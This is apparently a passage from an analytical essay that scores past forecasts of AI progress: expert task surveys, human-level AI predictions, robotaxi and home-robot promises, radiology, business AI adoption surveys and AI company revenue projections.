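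To see whether other dates would have done better, Levermore stretched or shrank every forecast's timeline by the same factor and scored the forecasts again. For example, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of matching human phone bankers within three years and a 50% chance within six. His method uses the last probability reached, so at five and a half years the forecast counts as 10%. Dividing the dates by 1.5 shortens them to two and four years, so the forecast counts as 50%. Because AI had not matched human phone bankers, the Brier score for that task worsens from 0.01 to 0.25.

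Answering simple factual questions shows the opposite effect. The experts gave this a 50% chance within five years, and AI had done it. Multiplying the dates by 1.5 moves the 50% point to seven and a half years, which cuts the forecast to 10% and worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.81. Over all 32 tasks, the results were:

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
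| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

These figures include a correction Levermore made after publication, when he changed his verdict on two tasks. This raised the score of the unaltered forecasts from 0.19 to 0.21. Moving the dates earlier or later still makes the forecasts worse, so the experts as a group show no clear tendency to expect AI too late or too early. The shuffled forecasts did worst, which suggests that the experts also had some idea of which tasks would come first. But the experts' score is only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

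The average also obscures errors in both directions. Applying Levermore's method to his published table shows that about 70% of the total squared error comes from six tasks that counted as 10% likely but happened. They include writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. His rounding exaggerates this share, because a task with a 10% chance of happening within five years and a 50% chance within ten still counts as 10% likely at five and a half years. Four other tasks, three involving video games and one folding laundry, had at least an even chance but had not happened. Levermore interpreted the results as showing that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

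This is evidence against a general rule that AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, because the same experts on the same day were too cautious about some capabilities and too optimistic about others. All their forecasts were about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain why some capabilities were later than forecast.

### The same questions in 2022

In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander scored the 2016 list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and reached a similar result. Six of the experts' dates were too early and six were too late. Only one miss fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

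He then looked at the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers, and found that its forecasts were much worse. Nine tasks had been done earlier than the 2022 medians and none later. Part of that result was inevitable, because the earliest median date was 2024, so no task could be late yet. But some of the errors are clear. The respondents expected an AI to beat top poker players in 2027, when one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five more tasks that they had expected to be four to ten years away.

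Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for how hard a task seems, regardless of the current year. The forecast dates moved a median of three years later between the two surveys. They would have moved six years if respondents had relied only on what sounded reasonable, and not at all if they had forecast consistently and learned nothing new. On this account, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "five to ten years" happened to be about right for language tasks in 2016 but was far too long in 2022. The good 2016 score is therefore weak grounds for trusting the next survey, and the 2022 errors fit the premise that capabilities arrive earlier than forecast.

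### The ten-year mark

According to Grace and colleagues, respondents to the 2016 survey gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, which meant by mid-2026. Adding up the ten-year probabilities implied by the dates in Levermore's table gives a slightly lower expected number of feasible tasks, about 18. Even that may be high, because respondents who gave dates put an even chance on a top-forty song within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%.

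The next table applies the survey's wording to eight tasks, using events up to December 2026. The due dates are the survey's median forecasts, combined across both ways of asking the question. The verdicts are informal and were made for this comparison, not by Levermore or the survey's organisers.

| Task | Due | Evidence | Informal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not done by 2023 | Late |
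| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not done by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, seeing only the screen | Mid-2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals, but did not work from the screen image | Late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | Done in 2023, by Alexander's scoring | Three years early |
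| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | Late 2027 | An apparently AI-generated song in the Hot 100 by August 2026 | Close, possibly early |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Early 2028 | Robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 | Two years early |
| Play a random computer game like a human novice after ten minutes | Late 2028 | Success at individual games only | Not done, not yet due |
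| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Probably over 20 years early |

The 5 km race is the biggest surprise, given how far behind robotics seemed in 2023. A self-steering humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Its average pace was about 12 minutes per 5 km, while the fastest men take nearly 13 minutes on the road. The previous year's winner needed 2 hours 40 minutes, so the forecast would probably have looked hopeless in 2025. In August another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new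 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Neither robot raced the best human runners over 5 km, but it is hard to deny that robots now have the ability the survey asked about.

It is less certain whether AI can compose a top-forty song. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, appears to be the first AI-generated hit in the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026). That does not necessarily mean it reached the top forty. Its chart position also reflects the audience of an established rapper, not only the quality of the composition.

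The forecast for laundry folding had clearly proved too early by 2023, but it is harder to say how late the capability is now. *Overly optimistic AI claims*, an online list of failed predictions, describes home robots that fold laundry as "largely experimental" in the mid-2020s. That description covers products for the home, whereas the survey asked what one well-funded lab could build. The Angry Birds task, like Cotra's birthday party, may be one that nobody has bothered to demonstrate.

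There is better reason to think that AI lacks the ability to play unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal unaided in 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* (2026), but success at one famous game is weak evidence that it could play a randomly chosen one. Researchers quoted in DeGeurin's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* doubt that current methods suit the general problem of playing unfamiliar games.

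By a rough count, 12 to 19 of the survey's 32 tasks are feasible. Levermore's ten plus the essay and the race make 12, and the Putnam would make 13. Four more look well within the range of 2026 systems but need testing on the survey's exact terms: translating like an untrained bilingual, phone banking, reading aloud like a voice actor, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it. Those four and the survey's two songwriting tasks would bring the total to 19. The experts' forecasts implied about 18, near the top of this range, so they were either about right or somewhat too optimistic about the number of tasks. The total could still rise, because Levermore's one-year rule would also count anything a lab achieves before mid-2027 as feasible by the ten-year mark.

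The forecasts were much less accurate for individual tasks. Angry Birds was expected to be the first task AI mastered, but AI still hadn't mastered it in 2023, while it mastered contest mathematics decades earlier than forecast. Moving all 32 forecasts earlier to correct for the claimed asymmetry would have made the mathematics forecasts more accurate and those for StarCraft and laundry less accurate.

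### Missed dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of machines that match people at everything have a worse record than forecasts of narrow tasks. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon also said humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work on rough ground and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep those jobs even if machines did everything better. Simon was separating what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and he was wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

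The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecasts for advanced machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

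Some famous quotations from the period are unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence. Muehlhauser notes that they worked in or near machine intelligence. Of the respondents, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50, so the median forecast was between 1992 and 2022. That was too optimistic, but far less optimistic than the famous quotations.

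Company leaders have since made forecasts whose dates have passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own models, said in an interview that artificial general intelligence, if defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive the next year, and within two years. By that deadline, in April 2026, AI systems had overtaken most people at many mental tasks, but none surpassed the smartest human in every area. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with its median date of 2050, clearly did not think artificial general intelligence had arrived.

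Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more careful forecast in October 2024. He wrote that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Because 2026 was the early end of a range, the forecast would not be wrong even if the year ended without such a system. One of the abilities he described was proving unsolved theorems, which his company's model has since done.

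In 2016, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that one goal for the next five to ten years was to "basically get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of missed predictions. A company's goal is weaker than a forecast, and perception is only part of general intelligence.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 AI and automation claims, twelve of them made since 2016, whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. Keenable says the misses cluster around cars, jobs, agents and artificial general intelligence. Such a list cannot show how often forecasts like these fail, because it includes only misses. It also leaves out forecasters who expected progress too late. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, may be one such forecaster. He said in October 2025 that making AI agents work would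 take another decade. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried newer coding agents two months later and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

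## Deployment forecasts for self-driving cars, robots and radiology

Self-driving cars provide the strongest evidence that people expect deployment too soon. In the second half of the 2010s, many carmakers and technology companies gave dates for their plans, and most of those dates have now passed. The table lists six well-known examples.

| Who and when | Promise | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
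| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Never launched; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" | 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such demonstration by then |
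| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis launched "at scale" in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | "Up to 20,000" electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | First public rides in 2025; about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 |

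Five of these promises concern deployment, and none has yet come true at the scale described. Some were hedged, as when Ford announced an "intent" and Waymo said "up to". Waymo's promise is the easiest to measure, and it was far off. The company has 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It had planned to reach that size around 2022, so if it succeeds it will be about five years late. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 6% of a million a day.

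*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews a 2017 list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the cleaning-robot maker iRobot, found that none of the eighteen predictions due by the end of 2025 had come true on time. By his reckoning, none had come true since either, although he uses a strict definition of self-driving. The executives had products and shares to sell, so their record may be better evidence about company promises than about forecasts in general.

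The promises less clearly show an asymmetry between capability and deployment. In October 2015, Google's prototype drove Steve Mahan, who is blind, around Austin with nobody else aboard. If that ride counts as the capability milestone, it came before any of the promises in the table, and the executives misjudged the time from one successful ride to a large service. They expected about five years, and it has already taken eleven. But a car that can handle any road and any weather a human driver can is also a capability milestone, and at the start of 2026 no company claimed to have one. Musk's coast-to-coast drive, which one car had to complete once, also missed its date. By that standard, the executives were too optimistic about the technology as well as its use.

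### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American competitors, and its expansion in 2026 has been slower than the company forecast but faster than one outsider expected. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it said it would enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo, but by October it looked likely to fall short. It operated in 15 US cities by the end of that month and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Brooks, who is generally sceptical of such plans, had expected it to reach only ten US cities by the end of the year.

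Counts of cities also depend on how open a service must be. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could download its app and order a ride. The company had opened in those cities earlier in the year and had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders there, so a forecast of "cities served" could resolve months later if it requires a service open to everyone.

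Amazon's Zoox uses a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel, and it could not charge for rides until the US road safety agency granted it an exemption. Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, describes the exemption as the first of its kind. It covers at most 2,500 cars a year. Paid rides were due to begin in Las Vegas the following month (Reuters, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). In September, Zoox began serving the Las Vegas airport, its first airport (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026). Its San Francisco rides were still free that month (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, 2026).

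Tesla's progress is harder to establish. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that all its taxis had a human driver in the car or following in another one. On 22 July Tesla told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A month later Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. By 3 September Tesla's count of miles driven without a safety monitor in the car had passed one million (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), so Brooks's description is probably out of date, at least for part of the fleet. In December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles but didn't say how many were supervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous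 Miles*).

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 15 US cities | Las Vegas (paid), San Francisco (free) | Mostly Texas and Florida |
| Vehicles | 4,000 | No current count; up to 2,500 a year allowed | About 1,300, by an outside tracker's count |
| Use | Over 400,000 rides a week in February | No published total | 10 million autonomous miles in all, some possibly supervised |
| Human aboard | No | No | Not in some cars; unclear for the whole fleet |
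| Remote help | Yes | Yes | Not clear from the company's mileage claims |

Miles driven are a poor substitute for rides as a measure of deployment. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California between July and September 2026 than in the previous three months, but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard. Demand then recovered, and in September the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier.

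The same data show that Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles. That is far less help than a remote driver in constant control would give. Brooks had written in January that remote help was believed to come every few miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the regulator's count covers stops and could miss advice given to moving cars.

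### Forecasters with less to sell

Forecasts by people without a product to launch are a better test than company promises. In 2016 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a public contest on electric and autonomous vehicles. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report that 1,530 people made over 9,500 forecasts on its 13 questions. Nine of the questions were about electric vehicles.

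Two of the four questions about autonomous vehicles resolved sooner than forecasters had first expected. For several weeks they thought it unlikely that any US state would pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its roads by the end of 2016, but California's governor signed one on 29 September. They also expected Tesla to wait until 2017 to let its driver-assistance system leave a motorway, but Tesla released that feature on 21 September. Forecasters initially gave Google a 30% to 50% chance of announcing public tests of its fully autonomous cars before 2017, then lowered their estimate. Google missed the deadline but announced tests in Phoenix less than four months later. Forecasters were right about the fourth question, whether an Uber self-driving car would have an accident while carrying a member of the public.

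These results are weak evidence against the premise that people expect deployment too soon. Two of the questions concern a law and a software release rather than how many people use self-driving cars, and all of them cover five months or less. People could predict the next software update accurately and still be badly wrong about whether robotaxis will arrive within five years.

The contest's sales questions weren't about AI, but they measured use, and the errors went both ways. Forecasters initially gave about an 80% chance that China would sell 500,000 electric vehicles in 2016. They had lowered it to 7% by the end of the year, but sales reached 507,000. They also put the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars as high as 85%, then near 50% for several months, and Tesla fell just short. People who follow a market closely over a few months don't seem to consistently overestimate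 its sales.

Longer-range forecasts have moved in one direction. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys leaders of the autonomous-vehicle industry every couple of years, and its *Where to next?* compares the latest expected dates with those from the 2023 survey.

| Milestone | Expected in 2023 survey | Expected in latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Urban pilots of private cars that need no human driver within set limits | 2030 | 2032 |
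| Commercially viable driverless trucks | 2031 | 2032 |

Respondents also lowered their expectations for ordinary cars. In 2023, 52% thought that by 2035 the mass market would centre on cars that let the driver stop watching the road at least some of the time. Now 39% think so, while 49% expect systems that still need constant supervision.

These forecasts have moved later, but none of the milestones has fallen due, so nobody can calculate a timing error, and the respondents could be wrong to have become more cautious. The survey shows that industry insiders now think their 2023 dates were one or two years too early. Many of them run the companies whose progress they are forecasting, so they have a stake in the answers. For trucks, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of being able to do a driver's work by 2027, a date that also hasn't arrived. They were forecasting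 feasibility, whereas McKinsey asked about commercial viability, which its respondents expect five years later. If both dates prove right, the lag between feasibility and commercial viability will have been forecast correctly.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the most cautious timeline. It notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s. The report projects that large robotaxi fleets will operate only in "select global cities" for the next decade, and that assisted vehicles, rather than autonomous ones, will dominate new private cars through 2035 and beyond. The robotaxi forecast is difficult to score because "select" could describe thirty cities or three hundred. If Waymo opens in all the cities it lists as next, the forecast would still be correct on a generous reading, but it would have given readers little idea of the growth.

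### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, when most of the executives' dates were still in the future, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He had worked in AI for 42 years and thought people were confusing the speed of research with the much slower speed of large-scale deployment. People often cite his record as proof that a sceptic about deployment was right.

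Brooks labelled most of his predictions "NET", meaning that an event would happen no earlier than a given year. He labelled a smaller number "BY", for events he expected by a given year, and a few "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. A prediction of "NET 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, and is correct even if it never happens. The NET predictions therefore can't show whether Brooks himself expected anything too soon, though they do show that he was right to reject the companies' dates.

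Only a BY date, the date by which Brooks predicted something would happen, can turn out to be too early, and his self-driving table contains just one. He predicted that some major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this was overly optimistic and that he knew of no city that had considered it, except perhaps Singapore. His BY date of 2026 for weekly suborbital tourist flights had become impossible to meet because both companies in that business had paused.

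Brooks thinks he was "a little too optimistic" overall, and his examples include NET ("no earlier than") predictions that are technically correct. He had predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He also says he was too optimistic about conversational AI that remembers its history with a person, which he had expected to see deployed in 2025. A more generous scorer might count chatbots that save notes about earlier conversations, but Brooks wants something closer to an ongoing understanding of a person's life. These admissions are useful evidence of what he privately expected, though they depend on his memory of what he meant in 2018.

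He was too pessimistic in predicting that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he declined to mark the prediction wrong, and instead created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what companies promised but rely on people behind the scenes.

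He has a reasonable case. Companies had promised cars that needed no human control, and much of the commercial appeal was saving a driver's wages. Waymo has remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and it pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. Its dependence on people became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm, and the staff couldn't keep up with the requests. Stationary cars blocked busy junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

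Remote help makes the cars less autonomous, but they still provide a taxi service. Brooks also complains that the cars select their own stopping places and rarely drop him at his door, but this seems too minor a restriction to explain the eight-year gap between the service's arrival and his forecast date. The cars are still not fully independent of human help, but the service arrived well before he expected, which reverses the usual pattern of deployment coming later than forecast.

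His later reviews make the strict definition harder to defend. He had also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In 2026 he decided to count Waymo's remotely assisted cars towards that total, since "the world has changed out from under me", though he still excludes cars with a safety driver in a front seat. He then declared the prediction correct 18 months early, because he did not believe Waymo could go from about ten cities to fifty in a year. Waymo had reached fifteen by October but would need to more than triple that by the end of 2027, so he will probably be right. The same relaxed definition would make the 2032 prediction wrong.

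### Robots in the home

Brooks's robotics predictions are unusual because they give separate dates for laboratory demonstrations and products. He predicted that a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. For a robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door, his earliest dates were 2025 for a demonstration and 2028 for deployment.

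By the middle of 2026 he had seen neither demonstration. Some household robots navigate well on one floor but can't manage a single step, and he says the homes in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear paths and no people. Food delivery robots need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third to take over remotely when something goes wrong. He had expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people get in and out of bed, wash and use the toilet, and in 2026 he knew of no system that could do even one of these jobs repeatedly and reliably.

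The delay in home robots is in capability rather than deployment, because no laboratory system can do the work. Brooks described the 2030 and 2035 product dates as "in real danger". A late product can't contradict a "no earlier than" (NET) date, so his remark makes sense only if he had also regarded the dates as rough expectations. On that reading, he was too optimistic about both the technology and its use.

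The robots that have beaten forecasts did so at different tasks. The humanoid that ran a half-marathon faster than any human in April 2026 followed a fixed course on a hard surface and did not have to open an unfamiliar door or step over a towel. Brooks has built robots for decades and is well placed to tell a staged performance from a general ability, but he also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots and has long criticized humanoids. Some humanoid makers still promise rapid adoption, and one chief executive expects the machines to be in 10% of US households by 2030.

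### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton's remark combines a forecast about capability, that machines would overtake radiologists by 2021 or 2026 at the latest, with advice about jobs. The advice has no date, but it implies that demand for new radiologists would soon collapse. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified in 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates.

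The implication about jobs was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *The algorithm will see you now* (Works in Progress, 2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (The New York Times, 2025) that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

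This growth happened even though AI products were widely available. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, over three quarters of all the medical AI devices it had cleared. Clearance allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose, but it doesn't establish that the product is better than a radiologist or that any hospital uses it.

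It is harder to judge whether Hinton was right about capability. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to assign each scan to one radiologist or two. Radiologists detected at least as many cancers in the AI group as in the group with standard double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, and the trial covered only one type of examination. Mousa found that most cleared products looked for one condition or a few, and that accuracy often dropped on scans from hospitals outside the training data. AI had therefore not overtaken radiologists across their work within five years. By the end of the ten years, it had overtaken them on at least some narrow tasks, but Hinton didn't specify how many would be enough.

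Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to do most of the reading, with AI making the radiologists more efficient. His clarification separates the claim about reading scans from the claim about the need for radiologists more carefully than his original remark did. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so even a correct forecast about reading scans would not have been enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would need.

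## Forecasts of users, business adoption and revenue

AI software can spread much faster than robotaxis. ChatGPT had 100 million users within weeks of its release (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). Unless someone had predicted a slower start, though, this isn't evidence against the idea that people expect deployment too soon.

The US Census Bureau collects businesses' forecasts of their own AI use every two weeks. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to about 200,000 businesses at a time, and since September 2023 it has asked each business whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use it during the next six months. Anyone can compare the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

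### What American businesses expected

| When asked | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Using AI about six months later | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 0.65 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| End of 2024 | 6.3% | 9.2% | About 9% | About 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 9.7% | 13.7% | Unknown (question changed) | – |
| November–December 2025 | 17.5% | About 21% | 20.9% | About 1 |
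| March 2026 | 18.9% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 19.8% | 22.8% | 24.2% | 1.5 |

Bonney and colleagues published the forecasts from September 2023 and February 2024. The 5.9% for the third quarter of 2024 is from PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs*, and the figures for the end of 2024 and September 2025 are from ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. Allen (2026) found in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that use at the end of June 2025 matched what businesses had expected at the start of the year. The later expected rates are from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), Fortune (2026) and LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*. The outcomes for those forecasts are from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Census results. The November–December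 row is an average of four surveys.

In 2023 and early 2024, businesses expected to adopt AI sooner than they did. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right, and they have since adopted it faster than they expected. The early errors were small in percentage points but amounted to long delays. Businesses expected use to reach 6.3% by March 2024, but it didn't until the end of that year, about nine months late. They expected it to reach 22.8% in October 2026, but it passed that level in the second half of August, about two months early.

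*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, examines the same survey and finds that adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and then close to expectations. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error within two percentage points, but accuracy varied greatly between industries. TechInformed reported that finance and professional services firms underestimated their own growth in late 2025. The forecasts from March and April 2026 came due after Highfill and Samuels had finished, and both were too low.

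Single surveys are noisy. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% within two weeks in early 2026 and then recovered, so a miss of less than a point means little. The gaps for March and April are larger, and use stayed above the expected level in every survey from late August on. The smallest businesses accounted for much of the unexpected use. In April, 19.0% of those with fewer than five employees used AI and 21.5% expected to, but an average of 23.3% used it over the six surveys to early October. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average was 40.7%, still below the 42.6% they had expected by late October.

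The expected rate also isn't quite a forecast, because it counts only businesses that answer yes. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, 21.6% of US businesses planned last winter to use AI within six months, 56.2% did not, and 22.2% were unsure. If one in fifteen of the unsure businesses went on to use AI, actual use would rise by 1.5 points, as much as the whole gap between expected and actual use for March. A business that tries AI in the third month and then drops it has done what it planned, but won't be counted at the end of the six months. The first effect raises actual use relative to expected use and the second lowers it, and nobody has measured the net effect.

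Still, businesses' answers reflect more than their current use of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that only about half of the businesses expecting to use AI were already using it, and that one in seven current users did not expect to continue. Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, compared each expectation with the later result and found that expected use began rising faster in August 2024, six months before actual use did.

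### Changes in the question

The September 2025 forecast can't be checked against an outcome because the Census Bureau changed its question that November. It had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many businesses would not take to include marketing or bookkeeping. It now asks about AI used in "any of its business functions". Measured use rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November, mostly because of the new wording. Comparing September's forecast of 13.7% with the 19% measured the following March would therefore wrongly suggest that businesses had badly underestimated their use of AI.

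A second change came in October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the change. It made little visible difference to the rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The outcome for April 2026 in the table uses the new wording, and the old wording would have made the forecast's miss slightly larger.

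Before either change, some commentators took the numbers as a sign of a slowdown. AI use among large companies fell from almost 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, and a finance professor at New York University said that trillions of dollars of planned AI investment "should probably be reconsidered". As measured by the broader question, use among large companies rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

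Other measures give different levels. At the end of 2025, according to Allen, about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce belonged to firms that had adopted some AI. These figures can all be right because large firms are few but employ most people. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half in September 2026. That figure covers customers of the payments company Ramp and counts any payment for AI during the month, as the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. A forecast that half of American businesses would use AI by 2026 would therefore match Ramp's data but be about double the Census Bureau's figure.

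The Census comparison is the most systematic test available of business adoption forecasts, and for the period after 2024 it gives little support to the claim that AI deployment arrives later than forecast. But businesses were predicting their own plans six months ahead, which is much easier than predicting an industry five years ahead. The carmakers' worst errors were about dates three to five years away.

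### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' internal projections extend somewhat further into the future. Most became public when the press reported what the companies had told investors, so the figures are less certain than audited accounts.

| Company | When forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2022 | Revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | About $3.7 billion |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | $850 million annualised by the end of 2024 | About $1 billion |
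| OpenAI | Autumn 2024 | Revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | Revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 (base case) | About $4.5 billion |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | $20 billion to $26 billion annualised by the end of 2026 | Over $30 billion by April 2026 |

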